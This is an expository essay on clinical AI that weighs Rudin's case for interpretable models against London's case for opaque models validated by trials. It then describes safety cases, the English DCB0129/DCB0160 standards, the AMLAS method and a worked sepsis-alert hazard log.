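Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for data such as laboratory values and diagnoses, where each input already means something. She calls the opposite view, which many developers hold, a myth. Rudin (2025) gives a mathematical reason in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

Whether a patient survives pneumonia depends on many things that no record contains. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model can predict that difference from the records alone. Rudin calls such problems noisy. When the data are noisy, a very flexible model tends to fit chance patterns in the training data and does worse on new patients, so the developer moves to simpler kinds of model. Among those, many different models are about equally accurate. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect,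 after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The more good models there are, the more likely one of them is readable. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues showed how noisier data increase the proportion of models that perform about equally well.

This makes a good readable model likely to exist, but the developer still has to find it. Rudin blames the bad reputation of small decision trees on poor search methods. The standard method, from 1984, picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Newer methods search for the best tree as a whole. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that on data in tables, a single tree about five questions deep can often perform about as well as boosted trees.

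The evidence from patients mostly supports her. In the 2015 study, the additive model with pairs had an AUROC of 0.858 for predicting pneumonia deaths, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with boosted trees at 0.78, while logistic regression reached 0.75. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) cites a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues that, according to its title, found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction.

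A newer comparison is less favourable to readable models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained models on 13 real datasets. The average AUROC was 0.917 for the opaque models, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. The opaque models would therefore put about 17 more of every 1,000 random pairs in the right order than the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between inputs, which a sum of separate curves can't express.

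That gap probably overstates how much performance a good readable model loses. The additive model had no terms for pairs of variables, and it used splines, a kind of smooth curve that did less well than boosted trees in Caruana's pneumonia data. But 0.917 is an average over four kinds of opaque model, and a developer would choose the best. It is fair to conclude that readable models often perform as well as opaque ones, or nearly so, on data from the patient's record, but each developer has to measure the difference for the task at hand.

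Rudin adds that comparing finished models misses part of the benefit of readable ones. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. Engineers could read the simple models, so they spotted errors in the records and in the team's assumptions, and correcting those errors improved accuracy more than changing the method did. A clinician who can read a model could find errors in hospital data in a similar way, for example by asking why no patient in the data has a normal heart rate.

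### Terms that mislead

Each term in an additive model shows exactly how the model uses an input, but not what would happen if a doctor changed that input. The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for patients whose blood urea wasn't measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Cancelling the test wouldn't make a patient safer. The predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first jump reflects retirement and a change of insurance, and whether the second occurs because doctors treat people over 85 differently, but they can't rule out an accident of the data.

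Correlated inputs cause a further problem, because the model can divide one effect among them in many ways. One patient in the readmission study had a predicted risk of 93%. The four largest terms were for the number of hospital stays the patient had ever had and the numbers in the last 12, six and three months. Together they added about 1.1 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. A recent stay appears in all four counts, so the share of the risk assigned to the six-month count alone means little. If a developer deleted that input and retrained the model, the other three curves would change to compensate.

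Related inputs can also undermine a repair. The pneumonia model includes wheezing and chronic lung disease as well as asthma. If the developers had removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, those terms could have picked up part of asthma's false protective effect. Editing the finished curve avoids this, but the editor still has to check related terms for the same error.

Caruana replies that opaque models depend on the same correlations, whereas a readable model at least lets an expert see and question them. That is a good reason to prefer the readable model when accuracy is equal, but it relies on the expert noticing the problem. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what every doctor knows. An expert might well miss a false term that sounded plausible.

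Large models are harder to inspect. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, and the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient and show the largest first. A doctor can then check the main reasons for one prediction, but nobody is likely to check the whole model.

### Readable models for scans

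Rudin's argument from noise doesn't extend to images. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving, and she accepts that huge neural networks dominate computer vision. A short list of pixel weights wouldn't help a radiologist anyway, so a readable image model needs units larger than single pixels that mean something to a doctor.

Rudin's own group built a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. It can identify a sparrow by matching the head and throat to those of sparrows it was trained on. Because the network calculates its answer from these comparisons, no second method is needed to explain it. In 2018 Rudin said these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on.

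DeepMind took a different approach that year with a system developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for eye scans that show the layers of the retina in cross-section. One network labelled each point as a type of tissue or a sign of disease, such as fluid. A second network used the resulting map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The system's referral advice was about as good as that of leading eye doctors. A doctor could look at the map and notice if the first network had labelled a shadow as fluid. To adapt the system to a different make of scanner, the researchers retrained only the first network, because the map meant the same thing whichever machine took the scan. Both networks were opaque, though, so a doctor who agreed with the map could still be unable to say why it led to a particular diagnosis.

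*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent network, which looks for early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The network splits each photograph into small overlapping squares, 33 pixels wide, and scores each square without using the rest of the picture. It then averages the scores and converts the result into a probability. During training, a penalty pushes most of the scores towards zero, so only a few squares affect the answer, and the software draws boxes around them. If a speck of dust on the lens led to a positive result, the doctor could see this because the speck would have a box around it.

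On the main test set, the readable network did worse than a standard opaque one, with an AUROC of 0.904 against 0.935, though Djoumessi and colleagues describe their accuracy as comparable. The readable network found 71% of the 1,838 photographs with retinopathy and the opaque one found 77%, a difference of about 100 photographs. The readable network also raised about 50 fewer false alarms, so part of the difference comes from where each network's threshold fell. On ten datasets from elsewhere, the readable network had a higher AUROC on four and a lower one on six.

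Six ophthalmologists, including three who co-wrote the paper, then judged photographs with and without the network's help. The researchers had chosen a difficult set on which the network was right 75% of the time. The doctors were right 61% of the time alone, 76% when they saw the network's answer and 79% when they also saw the boxes. The gain from adding the boxes could be chance. The boxes had a clearer effect on speed, cutting the average time per photograph from about 16 seconds to 12. None of the doctors saw an opaque network's answer with a post hoc heatmap, so the study can't show that a readable network helped them more than that combination would have.

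The design suits early retinopathy because the first signs are tiny and separate. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that it may explain advanced disease poorly, when damage covers much of the retina. It is also readable only down to the level of a square, because a deep network produces each square's score. The doctor has to work out from the picture what the network might have responded to.

### Language models

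No readable model can do what a large language model does in a hospital, such as summarising a chart or answering a question nobody anticipated. The closest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they labelled more than a trillion pieces of text with some 33,000 concepts and trained the model to pass its predictions through a layer that represents those concepts. For each word it produces, the software can list which concepts contributed and by how much. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept.

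By the company's own tests, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar models trained with two to sixteen times as much computing. That is a smaller loss than many would have predicted. But those models are far smaller than the ones hospitals can now buy, and good scores on general benchmarks are no evidence of safe medical advice. The list of concepts also doesn't fully explain a prediction, because some of the prediction bypasses the named concepts and a large opaque network determines which concepts apply. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a concept in a similar concept layer did not always change the output.

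Readable models are more promising for narrower tasks. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) presents CALM, a method that predicts a patient's outcome from clinical notes by adding up a contribution from each part of the text. A reader can see which part raised the predicted risk, but not how the language model scored that part.

A developer can also use an opaque model to write a readable one. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) describes a language model that drafts diagnostic rules, which people can then test, correct and keep in numbered versions like any other software. The hospital runs the rules without the language model. Rudin allowed for this in 2018, when she accepted opaque models as tools for exploring data. The approach works for a question that a hospital asks about every patient, such as whether to suspect sepsis, but not for holding a conversation.

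### What Rudin would require

Rudin's 2018 paper suggested that nobody should deploy an opaque model for high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. Under this rule, a seller of sepsis scores would have to withdraw an opaque product if an additive model matched it, but a hospital could keep an assistant built on a language model, since nobody can offer a readable substitute. The rule is therefore more permissive than her title suggests, and it doesn't address how to make the opaque models it allows safe. Someone must also decide whether close performance figures, such as 0.900 and 0.917, count as equal.

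Her second, weaker proposal avoids that dispute by requiring a firm that sells an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The buyer could then decide whether the difference in accuracy justified using the opaque model. The firm would have to do little more than train a good additive model on data it already holds.

Firms have a reason to resist both. Rudin doubts that a company could keep charging for each prediction from a model that fits on an index card, and she sees policy as the only way around this. Some firms keep even simple models secret, as Epic did with its first sepsis model, a regression.

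## The case for opaque models that have passed tests

In a 2019 essay in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, the Carnegie Mellon University philosopher Alex John London argued that a hospital may use a model nobody can explain, provided careful tests show it is more accurate than the alternatives. He pointed out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they worked, and that some treatments they thought they could explain turned out to harm people.

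### Treatments nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though how it works is still uncertain. London contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who can calculate whether a bridge will carry its load because they know most of the causes involved. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, so London trusts the results of a good trial more than the theory behind the treatment.

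Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, for example, because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

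London thinks a readable model can mislead in a similar way. One model that predicted which patients would return to hospital gave weight to a negative cocaine test. Knowing this doesn't tell a doctor how the test relates to readmission, or what to change to prevent it.

He also reinterprets the pneumonia case that Rudin's side relies on. He thinks the asthma pattern was not an error, because it correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that the lesson is to approve a model only for the decision it has been tested on. That would have protected the patients with asthma, but the researchers discovered the problem by reading a rule, which was much cheaper and safer than testing the model on admissions would have been.

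### What London counts as a test

London wants more than a high AUROC. He wants developers to state exactly what a model is for, as a drug's label does, and to find the conditions in which it stops being accurate. They should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. He also wants audits to continue after a hospital installs the model. Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator has not yet met this standard, because its published test used written cases and no patients.

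The general position, which philosophers call reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing the output of a process that reliably gives good results, even if they can't follow the process. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the same approach to forensic evidence, explains that an algorithm can count as reliable despite occasional errors. The evidence for its reliability includes its accuracy, how people designed it, what data they used and how they maintain it.

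A model that is right 95 times in 100 gives a doctor a good reason to believe each answer, but its record doesn't help her pick out the five that are wrong or justify leaving the model unchecked. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes an account on which trusting an algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. London's conditions support relying on a tested model but not trusting it in this sense, since he wants the audits to continue.

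### Why not ask for an explanation as well?

A hospital could test an opaque model and also ask for a post hoc explanation of each answer. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency or protection against bias that people expect from them. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains that a clinician shown a heatmap of a lung is likely to assume that the model noticed what she would have noticed in the highlighted area.

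Ghassemi and colleagues would rather see developers test their systems thoroughly on many different populations, but they don't want to abolish explanation methods. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using these methods to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns regulators that, at present, requiring opaque models to be explainable would in practice mean requiring post hoc explanations, with all their faults.

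Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the complaint about heatmaps applies mainly to images. A glucose level has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a high risk score. They also reject the idea that one must choose between testing models and explaining them. Trials are slow and expensive, and a developer can use an explanation method to find and discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. London could accept this use of explanations, because any model the developer kept would still have to pass the trial.

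### Do doctors meet the same standard?

Doctors often can't fully explain their own decisions. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of admission to intensive care, which can depend partly on a doctor's intuition or unconscious bias. London makes the same point about applying a trial's results to someone older or sicker than the people in the trial. Doctors doing this draw on associations that nobody can inspect, and an equally qualified colleague might reach a different conclusion. Doctors can usually give reasons, but people often come up with reasons afterwards that had little to do with the decision. A model is easier to check in one respect, because a researcher can run it on thousands of past cases and count the errors.

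Some philosophers conclude that critics hold AI to a double standard. Kempt and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote in their review, point to the leaflet in a packet of medicine, which lists the possible side effects. They think patients need roughly the same kind of information about AI.

Cinà and colleagues want more oversight of AI than of other medical interventions because it can spread quickly to many patients, may depend on accidental patterns in its data and can become less reliable when the data change. A fault in Epic's sepsis model could affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's blind spot affects her own patients. A nurse can also tell a doctor about a dialysis catheter that the doctor hasn't seen, but he can't enter it into a risk score that has no input for it.

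The comparison with doctors therefore shows that a hospital shouldn't reject a tool merely because nobody can explain it. Software may still need more checking than a doctor, because it can repeat one mistake in hundreds of hospitals. Researchers can study how often each makes serious mistakes, but how much extra proof to demand of software also depends on how cautious people want to be.

### The harm of doing without

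London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to make up for the lost accuracy. In the retinopathy study by Djoumessi and colleagues, for example, the readable network missed more disease than the opaque one but raised fewer false alarms. A clinic that chose the readable network would still have to explain how that choice benefited the patients whose disease it missed.

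Blackman and Veerapen make a mathematical version of this argument. Let M be all the possible models for a task, R the explainable ones among them, and A(m) the accuracy of model m. Since every model in R is also in M,

max A(m) over R ≤ max A(m) over M.

Requiring an explainable model can therefore never raise the best possible accuracy, and it may lower it. But no developer can search every possible model or measure its accuracy perfectly. Developers get whichever model their method finds in limited data, and a larger set of possible models gives them more ways to fit chance patterns. Rudin's engineers in New York also improved their predictions because they could read the models and correct the data. So a hospital can't tell from the inequality which of two actual products is better.

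Greater accuracy may not improve patients' health either. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen note that clinicians respond differently to software than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice, so some of the benefit may never reach the patient. London's demand for trials that measure real outcomes would deal with this. But it also limits his argument about harm, because until someone runs such a trial, nobody knows whether patients are worse off when a hospital doesn't use the tool.

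The Hypotension Prediction Index, a device that warns during surgery that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, might pass London's test. It analyses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. It uses variables chosen from millions of candidates and has no straightforward physiological explanation. Abgrall and colleagues credit it with preventing episodes of low blood pressure. They also advise clinicians to ask how any model compares with simpler ones, which for this device could include an alarm based on the blood pressure reading alone.

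### Taking advice from an opaque model

Doctors already use clinical guidelines even though, according to Blackman and Veerapen, about half of the recommendations in them rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh a recommendation against everything else they know about the patient and can decide not to follow it. Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can treat an opaque model's output the same way.

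They prefer this comparison to Durán and Jongsma's comparison with MRI scanners, which many doctors rely on without knowing how they work. The radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics, whereas nobody has a similar understanding of a deep network. But the comparison with guidelines also makes opaque models look better than they are. A guideline is written in words, so a doctor can see which patients it covers and question the committee that wrote it. The weak evidence behind many recommendations is a reason to improve guidelines, and it doesn't justify adding software with the same fault.

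Blackman and Veerapen also argue that many critics confuse using an opaque tool with letting it decide. One objection is that a patient couldn't appeal if an opaque system refused her a scarce treatment. Blackman and Veerapen find this objection compelling against a system that decides alone. But if a clinician made the decision after consulting the system, the patient could ask the clinician for reasons and challenge them. Blackman and Veerapen defend opaque models only as one source of advice among several.

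It isn't always clear which of these a hospital has. Melissa Beebe, the nurse in California, felt bound by a sepsis protocol that her hospital described as optional. If staff feel obliged to follow every alert, the software is in effect making the decision, even if the alerts are officially optional. Even a doctor who is free to disagree may struggle when the model's output conflicts with her judgment and comes with no explanation. She can order another test or look up how often the model is wrong about similar patients, but she can't look for a mistake in its reasoning. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians often struggled to catch such errors.

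### Software changes and molecules do not

A lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, so doctors often expect the results of a drug trial to hold elsewhere. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) argues that London's comparison of models with drugs fails on this point. A model may fail because a hospital uses a different camera, labels its data differently or treats different kinds of patient. Grote mentions a model for diabetic retinopathy that did better than expert ophthalmologists during development. When a hospital in Thailand tried it, poor lighting made many of the photographs impossible to grade. A supplier can also replace a model without changing the screen that doctors see, whereas a company that changed a drug's molecule would have a new drug to test.

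London's conditions partly answer this. Tests at several hospitals would expose some of the failures, repeated audits would catch others, and regulators could treat a substantially changed model as a new product. Blackman and Veerapen add that explainable models can also fail in new settings. The Thai case supports their point, because an explainable model would probably have had the same trouble with dark photographs, and a short local trial would have revealed the problem.

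Grote accepts that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to work elsewhere, but argues that opacity makes failures harder to anticipate. The models that detected COVID-19 from letters on chest X-rays support his view. Abgrall and colleagues report that researchers exposed those shortcuts with heatmaps and with a second network that altered the images to show which features mattered. An accuracy test at a hospital that marked its films in the same way might not have revealed them.

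This disagreement is factual and depends on how often models fail at a new hospital and whether local tests catch the failures in time. The difference between these models and drugs is also one of degree, because drug trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and go out of date, as Cinà and colleagues point out.

### Patients unlike those in the test

A test can also mislead within a single hospital if some patients differ from those in the study. The philosopher Berman Chan, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, argues that a doctor deciding whether to prescribe lithium knows which facts she is weighing, so she can choose another drug if the trials included very few people of her patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can judge an opaque model the same way if the developer publishes who was in the training data.

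That works for age and ethnicity, but not for a feature that the model uses and nobody thought to list. Doctors don't know everything that changes a drug's effect either, but they do know quite a lot. Although it is uncertain how lithium steadies mood, for example, doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the blood, so they can predict that it will build up in a patient whose kidneys are failing. They usually have no comparable knowledge about a deep network.

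Average accuracy can also hide poor results for a minority. Suppose nine-tenths of the patients tested belong to one group, and a model is right about 92% of them and 72% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 90%. Testing each group separately would reveal the gap, and Ghassemi and colleagues want developers to check that no marginalised group does disproportionately badly. Whether a hospital may use a tool that helps most patients but serves some poorly is a question of values, which an explanation of the model wouldn't settle.

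### Does the patient deserve a reason?

Holm discusses an imaginary case in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can describe the side effects and say that the system has been very accurate in tests, but can't say why it predicts that this operation will work better than the other treatments. Holm argues that this isn't enough when doctor and patient are supposed to make the decision together, though he accepts that proven accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

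Defenders of opaque models reply that informed consent has never required doctors to explain mechanisms. A patient taking lithium, for example, needs to know its benefits and risks. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Doctors also treat people whose illness has no known cause, or whom they diagnosed by ruling out everything else, without objection in the literature on consent.

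Blackman and Veerapen then argue that if the doctor has other grounds for choosing a treatment, she can explain those to the patient. If she has none, they say, she couldn't judge the model's explanation, so providing one would be pointless. The second half of this argument is unconvincing, because a doctor who couldn't have chosen the treatment herself might still recognise a bad reason for it, as any doctor would if a model treated asthma as protective.

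The woman in Holm's example could want several kinds of reason, and her doctor could give her some of them without explaining the model's internal workings. The doctor could tell her what the system counts as a good result, such as longer survival or a lower chance that the cancer returns, which matters because she might care more about something else. Holm imagines a patient who would refuse a treatment that stopped her doing an activity she loves. She would have to make that choice herself, however accurate the prediction. Grote would give patients general information about how a model works, either on the consent form or through their doctor. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, similarly argue that an account of how developers trained a system and where it works may be enough to justify using it.

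The woman still cannot learn from any of this why the system recommended the operation for her in particular. If her scans or family history also support the operation, the doctor can explain that. If the model's ranking is the only ground for removing a healthy breast, the doctor can offer only the model's record with other patients.

Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on values. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues would add explanation to the four standard principles of medical ethics, which are autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Members of the public may disagree. Abgrall and colleagues describe a study in which two citizens' juries put accuracy ahead of explanation in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanation more in criminal justice. Two juries are limited evidence of what patients in general want. Doctors also have to act within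 minutes when a patient has a stroke. A woman choosing between operations for breast cancer usually has longer, and she might reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate prediction if her surgeon can explain it.

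## The case for checking the whole system around the model

Safety engineers want a hospital to check its software together with the screens, staffing and routines around it, because problems can also lie outside the software. When a model flagged Adam Hart's patient in Nevada, the protocol called for fluid despite her failing kidneys. A readable model might have shown Hart why it flagged her, and a trial might have shown how often such flags were correct, but neither would have changed the protocol.

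Ibrahim Habli, a computer scientist at the University of York, and Mark Sujan, who studies safety in healthcare, are among the main advocates of this view. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, apply it to the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London. It recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure-raising drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis. Some of the fluid a patient loses is not entered in the electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much.

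The doctor makes the final decision, so she could catch this. But Habli and colleagues point out that the system adds little if she works out her own plan every time, and that nobody is checking its advice if she accepts it blindly. Her workload affects which of these she does, so a test of the system has to include her.

### Claim, argument, evidence

The engineers' main tool is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases*, a paper by Habli and others. The oil and rail industries developed their own safety cases after inquiries into serious failures. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* explains that those inquiries found that following regulations and measuring outcomes was not enough. Measuring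 outcomes can miss a hazard that hasn't yet caused harm, such as a faulty signal on a railway that has gone years without a crash.

A hospital starts with a claim, for example that its sepsis alert is acceptably safe for adults on six medical wards, with current staffing and an alarm threshold of 60. The claim covers only those conditions, so the hospital needs a new argument if it later turns the alert on in its maternity unit, where healthy women often have a raised heart rate and white cell count.

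The writers then divide the claim into smaller ones, often one for each hazard, until they can support each with evidence such as a test result or an audit. They also give an argument for why that evidence is enough. For example, a sensitivity of 60% doesn't show that the service is safe unless someone explains what will happen to the 40% of patients with sepsis whom the model misses.

A system can be "acceptably safe" and still carry some risk. The usual British test, according to *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* (Liberati, Martin and Lamé, 2023), is that the risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever writes the safety case has to state what risk remains and why it wouldn't be reasonable to reduce it further.

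### England's two standards

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require a safety case and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, the controls against it and the evidence that they work. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the software.

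Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital could write the other's safety case, because each lacks details the other has, such as how the model handles a missing blood test or who carries the hospital's alert phone at night. National approval doesn't relieve them of this work. When NHS Digital endorsed the safety work on a set of decision-support specifications, it stated in *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* that the manufacturer and the deploying organisation remained responsible for managing the risk.

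The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. A commentary listed on the website of the charity Patient Safety Learning, *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), argues that the standards were designed for predictable software with fixed logic. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* accepts that they don't adequately address AI. It also reports that focus groups in 2025 thought the means of enforcing them were insufficient. Health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, though future versions are likely to be binding. A public consultation on the changes closed on 11 September 2026.

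### York's method for the model

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out York's method for writing the part of a safety case about the trained model. The method has six stages, and at the end of each the developers write down the argument for what they have done.

1. **Scoping.** The developers decide which of the service's safety requirements the model must meet. If nurses check every patient for sepsis anyway, the hospital can tolerate more misses than if the alert is the only check.
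2. **Requirements.** They turn these into numbers they can test, covering both performance and robustness to unfamiliar inputs. A sepsis model might need a sensitivity of at least 60%, falling by no more than five points when the lactate result is missing. Readability counts as a safety requirement only if the developers can link it to a safety outcome.
3. **Data.** They specify what data would be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough. Hawkins and colleagues criticise a DeepMind model for acute kidney injury because 93.6% of its training patients were male. They also cite a study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled its labels by discussion instead of a majority vote.
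4. **Learning.** They train the model and test it on data set aside for use during development.
5. **Verification.** They check each safety requirement on a third set of data, which they haven't used to build the model.
6. **Deployment.** They connect the model to the rest of the software and test it again, since a correct model will give wrong answers if the laboratory system sends it results in different units.

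A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a car's emergency braking system. According to the paper, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

AMLAS covers the model and the computer it runs on, and assumes that someone else has set the right safety requirements for the whole service. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* notes that such methods don't fully address how clinicians and AI interact. Engineers can study this interaction with older techniques, such as a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if each step of a process came late, went to the wrong person or didn't happen.

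*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS's principles to the AI Clinician. It defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving little or no fluid and no other treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Across 984,269 decision points in intensive care records, clinicians had made one of these decisions at 21,489, and the original AI recommended one at 20,079. After the researchers retrained the AI with a penalty for each hazardous choice, it recommended one at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

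Those clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated, or nearly so, in 54% of instances, and some of them may have been right to. Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. No clinician saw the AI's advice, so the study tested the model against known hazards but did not test the service around it. Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

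### A hazard in a sepsis alert

In this invented example, a hospital plans to introduce a sepsis alert. Of every 1,000 patients on its wards, 40 have sepsis, and the alert flags 24 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent test of the first version of Epic's model found a sensitivity of only 33%.

The hospital's hazard log includes the entry "staff wait for an alert that never comes" and lists four causes for it. In this scenario, a nurse thinks a patient looks worse but sees no alert and decides to check again later, so the patient gets antibiotics hours late.

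| Cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a patient with sepsis a low score | Nurses continue their usual checks and can call for a sepsis review without an alert | Sensitivity on the hospital's own patients; an audit of the checks |
| Test results reach the model late | The screen shows "no current score" instead of an old one | A trial run in which engineers cut the data feed |
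| The alert goes to a phone that nobody is carrying | A second nurse receives it after ten minutes | Drills at night and at weekends |
| Staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance | Training includes patients whom the model missed | Time to antibiotics for patients who had no alert |

Only the first cause lies in the model, so reading the model or measuring its accuracy could reveal only that one. The last cause could cancel out the alert's benefit entirely.

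Before launch, the hospital runs the model without showing anyone its output. Staff treat 30 of the 40 patients on time: 20 of the 24 the model flags and 10 of the 16 it misses. This example assumes that every alert after launch leads to prompt treatment, so staff treat all 24 flagged patients on time. If they remain as watchful as before, they also treat 10 of the missed patients on time, for a total of 34. If they start to wait for the alert and catch only four of the missed patients, the total is 28, two fewer than without the software. The model's sensitivity is 60% in both cases because it flags 24 of the 40 patients in each.

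Even in the better case, six patients get late treatment. The hospital has to decide whether it could reasonably reduce this remaining risk, perhaps by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

The hospital can use the same figures to decide when to switch the alert off. The service does worse than no software if staff treat fewer than six of the 16 missed patients on time, since 24 + 6 = 30. To leave a margin, the hospital could suspend the alert when staff treat fewer than eight on time. With only 16 patients, though, that would happen by chance about one time in ten even if staff were just as watchful as before, so someone should review the cases before making the suspension permanent. If the data feed fails, the hospital should switch the alert off at once. In both cases it has to tell every ward, or staff will keep waiting for alerts.

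### Before and after launch

A hospital would normally begin with local validation, which means running the model on the hospital's past records. This can reveal differences in patients or in how staff code data. But past records can be misleading, because they may include results that staff entered hours after the model would have needed them.

Silent mode avoids that problem because the model works with whatever data have arrived at the time. How long it should last depends on how common the condition is. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

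1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92 patients with sepsis.

If 4% of patients have the condition, the model has to be run on about 2,300 people. Silent mode also can't show whether staff will wait for alerts, because they don't see any.

The hospital can use the results to choose a threshold by comparing how many alerts each setting would have produced per shift with how many the nurses could answer. A setting that suits the day shift may produce more alerts than two nurses can answer at night.

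The hospital then releases the alert in stages, starting with one or two wards while the others carry on as before, so that any problem affects fewer patients. It can watch whether nurses keep up their usual checks and whether patients without alerts wait longer for antibiotics.

After launch, the hospital monitors the model for drift. Missing inputs or a sudden change in the number of alerts may show up within days, but a fall in sensitivity can take months to confirm. Alerts also change the data used to judge the model. Nurses may take more blood cultures from flagged patients and so find more infections among them, which makes the model look more accurate. Or early treatment may prevent the decline the model predicted, so a correct alert looks false. Habli and colleagues therefore want a safety case that the hospital keeps revising with data from practice.

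Nurses and doctors may notice a problem before it shows up in the statistics. Yet in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues reviewed 32 frameworks for such tools and found none that suggested involving clinicians in monitoring after launch.

When the supplier updates the model, the hospital should run the new version silently alongside the old one and compare the patients on whom they disagree. If the new version flags 26 of the 40 patients with sepsis instead of 24, it may have added six patients and missed four that the old version flagged. Nurses may have learned to rely on the alert for patients like those four, so the clinical safety officer should look at their cases before approving the change.

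### Language models that the supplier can update

A language model that summarises charts has no alarm threshold, and it can give two different summaries of the same chart. Its supplier may run it on remote servers and replace it without the hospital installing anything. The newer model may be worse. Microsoft's researchers found that, without their orchestrator, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 on difficult cases.

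The hospital therefore needs a contract that keeps the model at a fixed version and requires notice before any change. It also needs its own set of test charts, each with facts that a summary must not omit, such as failing kidneys. Staff would run every new version on each chart several times, because the output varies. If the model omitted nothing important from 300 charts, the true rate of omissions could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit after no failures in n tests is about 3/n. At that rate, about ten of every 1,000 summaries would have a serious omission, so doctors would still need to check the chart before a risky treatment.

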